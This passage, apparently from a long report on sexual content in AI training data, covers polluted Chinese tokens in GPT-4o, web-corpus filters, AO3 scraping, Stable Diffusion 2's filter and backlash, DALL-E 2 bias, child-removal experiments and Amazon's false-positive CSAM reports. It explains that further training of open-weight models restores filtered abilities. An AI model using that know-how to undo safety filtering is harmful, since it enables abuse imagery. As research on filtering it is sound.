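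The team also tested the curves on four open corpora, the Pile, C4, Dolma and Roots, each with some Chinese pages mixed in. Curves from one corpus usually predicted another well, with at least 96% of polluted tokens falling between the upper and lower lines. The exception was Dolma, where only 60 to 69% fell between the lines drawn from the other three. On mC4, a multilingual corpus, the team used the method to estimate that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, but the true figure was 2.14%. The 0.5% figure would still be roughly right with an error of that size.

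Other problems are more serious. The paper gives the 0.5% once as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data and once as a share of all its training data. The second would mean many times more pages. The test with the Pile fits the second reading, but the formula measures shares of Chinese text, which fits the first. The result also depends on how often the name occurs per page, and OpenAI's sample may have contained pages that repeat it far more often than those in Common Crawl do.

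The study also reports, misleadingly, that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese "hello". The tokens are numbered 185,946 and 188,633, so the curve alone would give them almost the same frequency. But the formula also weights each token by its length, and nearly all of the difference arises because the name has five characters and the greeting has two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their estimate without OpenAI's data. The estimate is best read as a sign that pages using her name were surprisingly common in the tokenizer's sample. Those pages may have been mostly spam that used her name to attract visitors, probably without her consent.

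### Why tokenizer data may differ from training data

A developer normally builds the tokenizer first, from a sample of text, and can then clean the rest of the data or draw it from elsewhere. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) says only that the tokenizer's data and the model's training data are "often correlated". *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes vocabularies as built independently of the model's training data.

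Language Log quickly misread the finding about the 100 longest tokens as meaning that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. A commenter, Dominik Lukes, pointed out that this was true of neither the tokenizer's data nor the model's. Another commenter noted that spammers repeat long phrases, so a few pages can create many tokens. Zhang and colleagues found one such page in mC4. It was a news page with spam above and below the ordinary text, and a single gambling phrase appeared on it 67 times.

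When asked to repeat Chinese tokens, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time with normal tokens but only 54% of the time with polluted ones. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which does not have the polluted tokens in its vocabulary, repeated all the same phrases correctly. GPT-4o would probably have done better if it had trained on many pages containing the phrases, so OpenAI may have removed much of the spam after building the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the phrases were common in the first stage of training and missing from later ones. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o tends to respond to a polluted token with other polluted tokens, an association it presumably learned from text.

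OpenAI used an extended version of the same tokenizer for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* concludes that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites, because it could translate some of the odd tokens and so must have seen them. GPT-5 failed to translate many others, and even a correct translation does not show that a phrase came from an adult site, since moderators' blocklists contain the same phrases. GPT-4o and its successors probably trained on some of this text, but the amount cannot be inferred from the vocabulary.

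### Pornographic spam on the Chinese web

A later study partly by the same team, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), examined corpora directly. It took small samples of 11 open Chinese corpora, built a tokenizer from each and classified the long tokens. Adult content made up 76.1% of long-token occurrences in OSCAR, a lightly processed extract from Common Crawl, and 0.3% in mC4, where gambling made up another 23.2%. Adult content's share was below 2% in the other nine corpora, and below 0.25% in most of them.

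They also sampled the Chinese part of Common Crawl every February from 2021 to 2026. The adult share rose from 24.7% in 2021 to 55.9% in 2023, fell to 28.0% in 2024 and reached 68.7% in 2026. With only one crawl a year, it is hard to tell a trend from a temporary burst of spam.

These percentages cover only tokens of three or more characters, so they are not shares of pages or of all Chinese text. Most everyday Chinese words are shorter than that, while spam is full of long set phrases. This probably explains most of the gap between the 2026 study, which classes 25.4% of mC4's long tokens as polluted, and the 2025 study, which gives a figure of 2.14% for mC4's Chinese text. The method does not carry over to English, because English tokenizers split phrases at the spaces, so the low number of pornographic tokens in an English vocabulary is not evidence that the English web contains less pornography.

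*What's in the Box?* (2021) searched a sample of English Common Crawl pages for sexual terms taken from adult websites. It found at least one term on 2.36% of pages and ten or more on 0.73%. A single term could easily come from a news story or a health page, so 0.73% is probably closer to the share of pornographic pages, though any fixed list of terms will miss some of those pages.

### Blocked sites, word lists and classifiers

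The text filter that needs the least computation checks only a page's web address. Many developers use UT1, a set of blocklists usually used to control internet access in schools. Its adult list had about 3.7 million entries in 2022, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) first rejects every page from a site on any UT1 list, then looks for forbidden strings in the remaining addresses. One match is enough for some strings, but more ambiguous ones count only if two appear together. In a reported run, the blocklist removed 0.26% of tokens and the string checks removed another 0.08%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that filtering addresses for banned words removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. Not all of the removed text was sexual, since UT1 also covers gambling and other subjects.

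A filter that checks web addresses misses sexual text on sites that look harmless, such as the spam on the mC4 news page. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering a very large number of languages, also used a blocklist to remove adult sites. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) still found several clusters of adult spam in the Slovak part of that corpus.

Word lists filter by the text itself. The makers of C4 removed any text containing a word on a public list of obscene terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the result in 2021 and found that the list had also removed harmless text about sexual minorities, because words that describe gay and lesbian people also appear in pornography. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) summarises the audit as showing that the filter reduced mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

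Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested the same list on English pages from August 2024, where it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Across all the harmful-text filters they tested, "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women. Some of the removed text was no doubt pornographic, but a sentence about a performer's lawsuit or working conditions can contain the same words. A model trained on the remaining text may therefore learn less about performers as people.

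Word lists also go out of date. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that adult vocabulary changed much faster from year to year than ordinary vocabulary, and they think this is because blocked sites keep reappearing under new names.

A trained classifier can use context. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) presents a Turkish language model. To filter its training data, the developers had a large model grade sample pages for quality, with instructions to give adult and gambling text zero. They then trained a smaller, faster classifier to imitate those grades. They first kept only pages graded 3 or higher, but lowered the threshold to 2 after finding that most pages graded 2 were genuine news, recipes and articles. Some of these pages contained a suspicious word only by accident, such as "bet" inside *Betondan*, a form of the Turkish word for concrete.

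Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested flagged 459 sentences, and another flagged 2,649. General quality filters do not replace these classifiers. One trained to keep text resembling Wikipedia removed about 15% of sentences but left roughly nine in ten of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Most of these tools screen for insults and hatred as well as sex, so their results do not show how well they remove pornography in particular.

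Some developers choose their sources instead. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, built a corpus of 211 billion tokens mainly from openly licensed, public-domain and government text, along with synthetic text. They filtered the text with word lists for obscene, adult and CSAM-related material, and removed English Wikipedia biographies of living people to reduce the risk that a model would memorise facts about them.

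### Whether explicit text changes a model

Few experiments isolate the effect of sexual text. The nearest result concerns toxic language, which includes sexual text as well as insults and threats. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study led by Shayne Longpre that found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising it. If the same is true of sexual text, a developer who removes all of it may make the model less useful for moderation.

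Removing sexual text need not damage a model's general ability. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on MixtureVitae, a dataset that filters out sexual text, came close to models trained on some leading web corpora in standard tests. But Nguyen and colleagues also changed the sources, the other filters and the amount of instruction data, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing sexual text.

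*Prototype Language Models* (2026) steers a finished model away from sexual text without changing its original training data. In published examples, explicitness fell from 2 to 0 on a three-point scale, while writing quality stayed at 1 out of 2. The steered model continued one opening about explicit content with a discussion of camera configurations. This suggests a developer can suppress explicit writing after training, at least for simple prompts, but the model may still contain what it learned from the explicit text.

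### Fan fiction and the Archive of Our Own

Much of the sexual writing online is neither spam nor commercial pornography. Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit site where fans publish stories based on existing books, films and games. It requires only that works be fan-made and that users not pass off other people's work as their own, so it allows explicit fiction. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, contrasts AO3 with FanFiction.Net, which purges adult stories.

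The archive is large enough to matter in a web corpus. According to Gizmodo, it held 32 billion words in 2019, when it had about five million works. English Wikipedia had 4.2 billion words when the article was published in 2023. Gizmodo thought that most of the archive's 2019 text was in Common Crawl and noted that nobody had told the writers. The Organization for Transformative Works, the site's parent body, explains in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to copy the archive again. It could not remove stories from existing datasets.

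In early April 2025, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, uploaded a copy of about 12.6 million AO3 works. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* says the uploader went through work numbers 1 to 63,200,000 and took everything that was publicly accessible. Each entry contained the story's full text, author's name, tags and warnings. The warnings would have helped a developer remove explicit stories, or select them to train a model that writes erotica. The copy did not include works that authors had restricted to logged-in readers, but restricting a story also means fewer people read it.

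*Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* describes two long-standing rules among these writers: never charge for fan fiction, and never steal another person's work. AI training can break both rules, because a company may earn money from a model trained on stories their authors gave away. The Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* also links the writers' anger to fan writing being non-commercial. For many authors, then, being offered a fee would not resolve the objection.

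Hugging Face disabled access after a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the fan-run wiki Fanlore, the uploader had also copied six other creative sites, and filed a counter-notice that had received no answer a week later. Such a takedown depends on copyright, so it can help the author of a story but not people whom someone else has written about.

The developers of Apertus, an open language model, try to honor websites' refusals retroactively. If a website now blocks any of several AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's, they remove its pages from every crawl since 2013, according to *Apertus* (2025). Applied to AO3, this rule would remove even stories that Common Crawl had copied before December 2022, but not copies reposted on sites without such a block.

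### Fiction and real people's words

The author is the person with a claim over an explicit story about invented characters, because the story does not reveal any real person's sex life. The author may object to the copying, the loss of credit or the use of their pseudonym in a dataset. Explicit stories about real celebrities differ because the celebrities have not agreed either.

A post about someone's own life can expose both the writer and a former partner who never knew about it. The adult Reddit communities described earlier included posts that appeared to concern images shared without consent. Leaked private messages are even more sensitive, because neither person meant to publish them. Dataset builders remove some personal details. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* reports that 3.74% of documents in the Slovak sample contained a marker where software had removed details such as an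 email address, and only 0.009% still had a real address. But a name, a town and an account of a relationship can identify a person even without an address.

The difference is greater for text about children. Writing a story about an invented child does not involve abusing a real one, though the story may still be illegal in some countries and could teach a model to write more like it. According to Fanlore, some fans wanted to report the hosts of the AO3 copy to the authorities partly because it contained "underage content". A groomer's messages to a real child, by contrast, are a record of abuse, and a model that reproduced them would expose the victim again.

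The hash lists described earlier identify known images and cannot find newly written text. Word lists can find some of it, but the same words appear in survivors' accounts, court reports and advice to parents. Removing all of these documents would protect some victims' privacy, but it would also remove text that could help a model recognise grooming or answer a child who asks for help. A developer could reasonably keep published advice and court reports while excluding private messages, but would need to know where each document came from.

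## Stable Diffusion 2 and the effects of filtering

In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after removing sexual pictures from the training data. Users protested, the company loosened the filter within weeks, and few people built anything on version 2. OpenAI had filtered the data for its own generator, DALL-E 2, earlier that year and found that the filter removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Later experiments removed pictures of children instead.

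### The filter and the reason for it

To train version 2.0, Stability AI selected attractive pictures from LAION-5B. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it then removed adult content with LAION's NSFW classifier. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists a threshold of 0.1, which it calls "conservative". The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, so this threshold excluded many pictures that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

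The model card does not give the number of pictures removed. At the same threshold, CommonPool's classifier flagged about one in seven randomly chosen pictures, though LAION's classifier may have flagged a different share.

Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision to users on Discord. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He was concerned about the combination problem described earlier. It is more serious for open-weight models because people run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot see or refuse their requests.

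Mostaque also argued that it is easy to add something to a trained model but hard to remove it. On this view, the company should leave sexual content out of the base model, and users who wanted it could add it through further training.

### Protests and a looser filter

Many users called the change censorship. The group behind Unstable Diffusion, a sexual image model, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators compared image generators to a brush, since nobody restricts what artists draw with one. But almost anyone can request a convincing nude of a stranger from a generator, while few people have the skill to paint one. Mostaque replied that none of his critics had given a good reason to publish a model that included both sexual content and children.

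Some of the complaints stemmed from version 2.0's new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's request, rather than from the filter. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data that, according to Mostaque, contained many more celebrities and artists. Requests for a named artist's style therefore stopped working, although Stability AI said it had not removed any artist's pictures. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported that celebrities had also become harder to depict.

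Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company said that images of buildings, landscapes and wildlife had improved, but that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, it trained version 2.0 further with a looser filter. It said that the looser filter still removed adult content, with fewer false positives, and that the new model drew bodies and hands better.

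According to Microsoft Azure's *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, the threshold for excluding a picture rose from 0.1 to 0.98 in the later training. A picture with a score of 0.9 would have been excluded from version 2.0's data but could be used for version 2.1. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) also describes version 2.0's filtering as rigorous and version 2.1's as much more lenient. The company's statement that it still removed adult content is therefore true only of pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly adult.

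### How people used each version

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared how people used three generations of Stable Diffusion. The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and other institutions, searched the model-sharing site CivitAI for explicit images and for models that users had tagged as NSFW. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

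| Version | Search results for explicit images | Models tagged NSFW | NSFW models per other model | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

The image counts are totals from three search terms, so they may include some pictures more than once. The site stopped counting at 100,000 results per term, so two of the figures are minimums.

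Version 1 had about 200 times as many explicit models as version 2, but it also had about 80 times as many other models. Most of the difference is therefore because hardly anyone used version 2 at all. Explicit models were also a smaller share of the total for version 2, about 17% compared with 33% for version 1 and 41% for SDXL.

The filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". But the new text encoder and the shortage of people in the training data also gave users reasons to leave, and the researchers acknowledge that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed. Users who disliked the filter could keep using version 1, which was still available. The counts cannot show whether the filter reduced the total amount of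 explicit material people made.

NPR cited the study in July 2026 in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report carried by Michigan Public, and said that a later version generated a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2. But the researchers counted what people posted and tagged on a website and did not test the models' output.

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, and generated ten pictures from each with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Automatic safety software flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual pictures than 1.5 when prompts contained explicit words, but some art-related prompts still produced pictures of nude women. Wu and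 colleagues did not test version 2.0, which had the strictest filter.

SDXL therefore had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures in this test but the highest explicit share on CivitAI. These results are compatible because Wu and colleagues tested the models as Stability AI released them, while many people on CivitAI use versions that others have adapted, and a model that rarely produces nudity when released can be trained to produce it more often.

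Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered SDXL's training data, and the indirect evidence about what the data contained is inconclusive. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people use the model that the company had resumed training on sexual content, while Wu and colleagues guess from the model's test results that it had not.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and human anatomy

Complaints about bodies returned in June 2024, when Stability AI released a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 that often drew badly deformed people. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's disastrous launch could change the AI landscape forever* reports that some users thought the company had caused this by filtering adult content out of the training data. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reports the same explanation.

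The failures of Stable Diffusion 3 are weak evidence that removing sexual pictures from training data makes a model worse at drawing bodies. The explanation is plausible, since pictures of unclothed people show how limbs and torsos join, and Stability AI had admitted that version 2.0's filter removed many pictures of people. But Techzine describes the cause as speculation, and version 3 also differed from earlier models in other ways. A proper test would compare two models that were identical except for the filter.

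### Missing women in DALL-E 2's data

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data because the model would otherwise have learned to produce them on request, and might have done so even in response to innocent prompts.

OpenAI then noticed that models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the dataset by 14% and of the word "man" by 6%. Two likely reasons are that women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men do, and that the classifiers may have flagged harmless pictures of women more often than harmless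 pictures of men.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count more heavily in training. *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* gives the example of a filter that removes more pictures of dogs than of cats. The developer can in effect repeat the remaining dog pictures until the balance matches the original data.

The same arithmetic works for the words "woman" and "man". If the original data had 100 captions with each word, 86 with "woman" and 94 with "man" would remain after filtering. The developer could restore the balance by counting each "woman" caption 94/86 (about 1.09) times as heavily as each "man" caption.

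Reweighting reduced the bias significantly, according to The Decoder, but it can only give more weight to pictures that passed the filter. If the filter had removed nearly every picture of a woman breastfeeding, giving more weight to portraits of women in offices would restore the proportion of women but not the pictures of breastfeeding.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests, which it could do because people used the model through OpenAI's own service. Stability AI had no such control over a model that people had downloaded.

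### Finding the children in a dataset

Mostaque had said that an open model could include children or sexual content, but not both. Stability AI removed the sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested the other option, removing images of children and leaving everything else.

They chose children partly because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. OpenAI, Meta and Google had also pledged to follow Thorn's advice on separating children from adult content, but nobody had tested whether this separation worked. The researchers counted paintings and other artistic depictions of children, and pictures of only part of a child's body, because a model can learn from these too.

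Some of the detectors estimated age from a face, or from a face and body together. Others used general image models to determine whether a picture contained a child. For captions, the researchers tried a large language model and lists of up to 556 words for children, including misspellings. They also combined detectors, counting a picture as showing a child if either the image or the caption suggested one.

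The detectors were tested on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face, two datasets of captioned web pictures. For each type of input, the table shows the method that found the most children. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of pictures without children that the detector flagged.

| Input | CC3M: children found | CC3M: wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: wrongly flagged |
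|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions helped to find children that the image detectors had missed. But the best method for CC3M searched captions for words even inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration". Partly for this reason, it also flagged more than a third of the pictures without children.

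Checking a dataset the size of LAION-5B's English part one picture at a time would take 10 to 476 years with the best methods. A company could divide the work among many computers, but this would cost more. The researchers lacked the resources to run the most effective method on all of LAION-Face, so they used one that found 87.3% of the pictures of children. It removed about 9.2 million of the 34.3 million pictures. They estimated that roughly 5.6 million of the removed pictures showed no child and that about 519,000 pictures of children remained.

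### What filtering children changed

Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of models on the two datasets, using Stable Diffusion 1's design. The models in each pair differed only in whether the researchers had removed the training images in which children were detected. Paid raters then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses, the harmless stand-in for abuse images.

The researchers measured protection by the smallest number of attempts that would give a user at least a 95% chance of succeeding once or more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

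With the researchers' own prompts, a user needed 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model. Automatically improving the prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Needing 12 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per attempt, which is far too high for a safeguard. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want success to take as long as 20 years. At five seconds per attempt, that would mean no more than about one attempt in 42 million could succeed.

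The LAION-Face model was trained on a larger dataset, which may explain why it needed fewer attempts. If so, the filter would be even less effective for a commercial model trained on billions of images.

Filtering still had a clear effect. On a seven-point scale, raters were more than two points less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The children they recognised looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so this change would not prevent the generation of CSAM.

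Further training on pictures of children restored most of what the filter had removed. The filtered models then needed almost as few attempts as the unfiltered ones, though the children still looked two or three years older. In a small test, filtering made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child.

A better detector would not solve this problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated perfect filtering by testing an existing model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character from prompts alone, but it could after further training. The researchers conclude that filtering gives "limited protection" to models whose weights stay private and "no protection" to models that anyone can download.

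Filtering also changed ordinary pictures. The LAION-Face model became worse at generating playgrounds, probably because nearly every playground picture in a dataset of faces contains a child. The CC3M model, which was also trained on pictures without people, did not have this problem. Both models generated mothers who looked older than those from unfiltered models. When the researchers used a detector that wrongly flagged fewer pictures, the LAION-Face model no longer made mothers look older, so the first filter had probably removed many young women misclassified as children. But the more precise filter made playgrounds harder to generate on CC3M.

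A standard measure of image quality showed almost none of these changes, so a developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that filtering had no drawbacks.

The experiments do not show how well Stable Diffusion 2's filter worked, because Stability AI removed a different concept. They also used much smaller datasets than commercial developers do, and most of the pictures showed faces, which abuse images may not. The result for altered models is more likely to apply to both approaches, since further training can in principle teach a model any subject its developer left out.

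### Whether to filter an open model

A developer can attach safety software that checks requests or finished pictures, but a person who runs an open-weight model can choose not to use it. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, so it still has some effect when nobody supervises the user. Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering cannot prevent misuse but makes it harder, because someone must first collect suitable pictures and retrain the model.

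Kamachee and colleagues disagree with Creţu and colleagues mainly about how much such obstacles matter. Creţu and colleagues consider offenders who already break the law, cooperate with one another and can wait. Kamachee and colleagues also consider the many people who would not make a fake nude if it took much effort. Filtering probably deters some of these people, so "no protection" is too strong if it means no effect on anyone. But once one person does the extra work and shares an adapted model, or builds a simple app around it, everyone else can avoid the obstacle.

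Alibaba reports that it filtered all the training data for Wan, its open video model, using NSFW scores, but it gave no threshold and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. They found that people still used Wan disproportionately for explicit video. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on an anonymous forum, found that the main tools there were open-weight models, including one whose developers had reported filtering.

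The protection therefore also depends on the websites that distribute adapted models. When CivitAI banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site. Removing such models makes them harder to find for a while, and filtering the base model's training data makes replacements harder to produce, so the two measures work better together. Researchers are also developing training methods that make a removed ability harder to restore.

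Filtering makes the model less useful to people with lawful uses for it. None of these studies tested medical illustration, but a filter that removes nudity could well leave a model unable to draw a breast examination accurately. A health publisher could train the model further on suitable pictures, though this requires skills and money that many publishers lack. Artists lose the ability to generate nudes and erotic work, but they could also train the model further. Recommending this is somewhat awkward for defenders of filtering, because offenders can use further training to undo the filter's effects.

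In *World Simulator*, Cole and Grierson (2026) made an artwork about this loss. They passed scenes from a 1971 gay erotic film through Wan, which turned the couples into kitchen appliances, strange buildings and abstract flesh. The artists chose the most effective sequences from dozens and stopped the process early to get ambiguous shapes, so the result doesn't measure what the model can depict. They object to companies marketing video models as simulators of the world when sex is absent from the models. They don't oppose safety features or want developers to train general models on pornography.

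## Amazon's scan of its training data

Developers also scan training data for known images of child abuse, but few publish what they find. Amazon's results became public because of the volume of its reports: in 2025 it sent NCMEC nearly 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in data it had collected to train AI models. Journalists and politicians at first believed the reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon has since checked the files and says 99.6% of the reports were false positives.

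### More than a million reports

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for suspected child sexual exploitation. It began counting reports related to generative AI in 2023, when it received 4,700. It received 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon. In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation revealed what Amazon's reports were about. The Star republished it as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*.

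The increase was already known by July 2025, when the New York Times reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, or about 78%. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a lower total of 440,419 for the same months, compared with 6,835 a year earlier.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that an automatic tool had found the files by matching their hashes against those of known abuse images of real victims. The spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material and that Amazon had removed the files before training its models. About 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Amazon would not say at the time how it had obtained this data. In its later transparency report for 2025, Amazon says that it scanned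 billions of publicly available items, and that the 1,098,047 it reported were images and videos from the public web.

### Mistaken for AI-generated images

The CyberTipline form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical instructions, a company should tick it if it believed that a file contained AI-generated content. Companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for abuse images, when a user uploaded a known abuse image to an AI tool, or when a scan found a known abuse image in training data. A company could explain why it had ticked the box in an optional free-text field.

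In July, The New York Times ran the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction a day later, saying that the 485,000 reports also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports. In a September post, NCMEC called the increase alarming and did not mention training data.

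Politicians repeated the mistake. A press release for a US Senate bill meant to keep CSAM out of AI models cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was spreading fast. An accurate description of Amazon's reports would have been more relevant to the bill's purpose. In March 2026, a month after Bloomberg's investigation, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC about its testimony that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited the figure of 440,419. He also cited Bloomberg's article, but did not connect it to the figure.

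In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blamed both NCMEC and Amazon. When she interviewed NCMEC's staff about the form in February 2025, they already knew that companies used the box in different ways. She argued that NCMEC should have corrected the public misunderstanding and replaced the box with more precise options. She also criticised Amazon for knowingly sending hundreds of thousands of reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst", and said a few sentences of explanation at the start would have prevented the confusion.

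A contact at NCMEC replied that the organization was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system, partly to allow more detailed reports. But the contact said that companies decide almost entirely what to include. Amazon's reports had not included the file, its hash, or any information about where or how Amazon had found it. NCMEC also said that it had learned only the week before that many of the reports were false positives.

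Amazon disputes part of this account. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that when it set up a separate channel for these reports in 2024, it warned NCMEC that they would not contain enough information to act on. Amazon said it kept the channel separate so that these reports would not make its other reports less useful.

NCMEC's complaint about the missing details is fair, but it does not explain why NCMEC published the totals without a breakdown. NCMEC knew that most of the reports came from one company and contained almost no information, and it could have said so without a new reporting form. Pfefferkorn calculated that reports from Amazon's AI account had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025, and asked whether NCMEC had ever called Amazon to find out why. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat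 on its board, so the two organisations could easily have discussed the increase.

Some of the corrections understated how much AI-generated CSAM is reported. Pfefferkorn concluded that companies report very little of it, partly because Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". McNulty may have been thinking only of training data. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, published later, counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing AI-generated CSAM, making it or trying to make it. NCMEC's staff also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The Times described a real problem, although most of the reports it cited were about something else.

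Pfefferkorn and Techdirt also described Amazon's reports as matches to known images of real victims, but both said that many of the matches might be false. Amazon's later review found that nearly all were false.

### Why a loose threshold causes so many false alarms

Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which accepts weaker matches to miss fewer abuse images. The number of false alarms this causes depends heavily on how rare the illegal files are.

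In a hypothetical scan of five billion files, one file in a million is illegal, and the scan catches all 5,000 of them. It also wrongly flags one in ten thousand of the harmless files. Because almost all the files are harmless, even this low error rate produces about 500,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of the flagged files are illegal.

More generally, suppose that a share *p* of the files is illegal, and that the scan catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The proportion of flagged files that are illegal is then

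*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the scan catches every illegal file and *f* equals *p*, about half of its flags will be correct. To reach that level in the example, the developer would have to reduce wrong flags from one in ten thousand harmless files to one in a million.

Amazon's results were worse than the example. Its reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 flagged files as CSAM and rejected the other 1,093,671, or about 250 false alarms for every correct flag. Amazon has not said exactly how many files it scanned. If it scanned five billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 4,600, and about one file in 1.1 million was confirmed CSAM.

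A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to remove from training data. Losing a million harmless files out of billions should make almost no difference to a model, while a stricter threshold might leave abuse images in. But reporting every flagged file leaves other people to deal with the errors. Amazon could have removed everything the tool flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed. Human reviewers already check hash matches on its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which reported 21,437 images in 2025.

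Checking the training data would have been a large but manageable job. At an assumed ten seconds per file, 1.1 million files would take about 3,050 hours, or roughly eight weeks for ten people. Some of them would have had to look at abuse images, which is distressing. Companies also have a legal reason to report first and check later, because they must report suspected CSAM. Techdirt notes that the penalties for missing something are severe enough to encourage over-reporting.

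The Washington Times (2026) describes investigators overwhelmed by false positives and pursuing bogus leads. Amazon's reports probably wasted less police time than might be expected from their number, because they contained too little information for anyone to follow up. The greater harm may have been that NCMEC could not pick out the 4,376 correct reports, because it had neither the files nor their hashes.

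### How much the review settles

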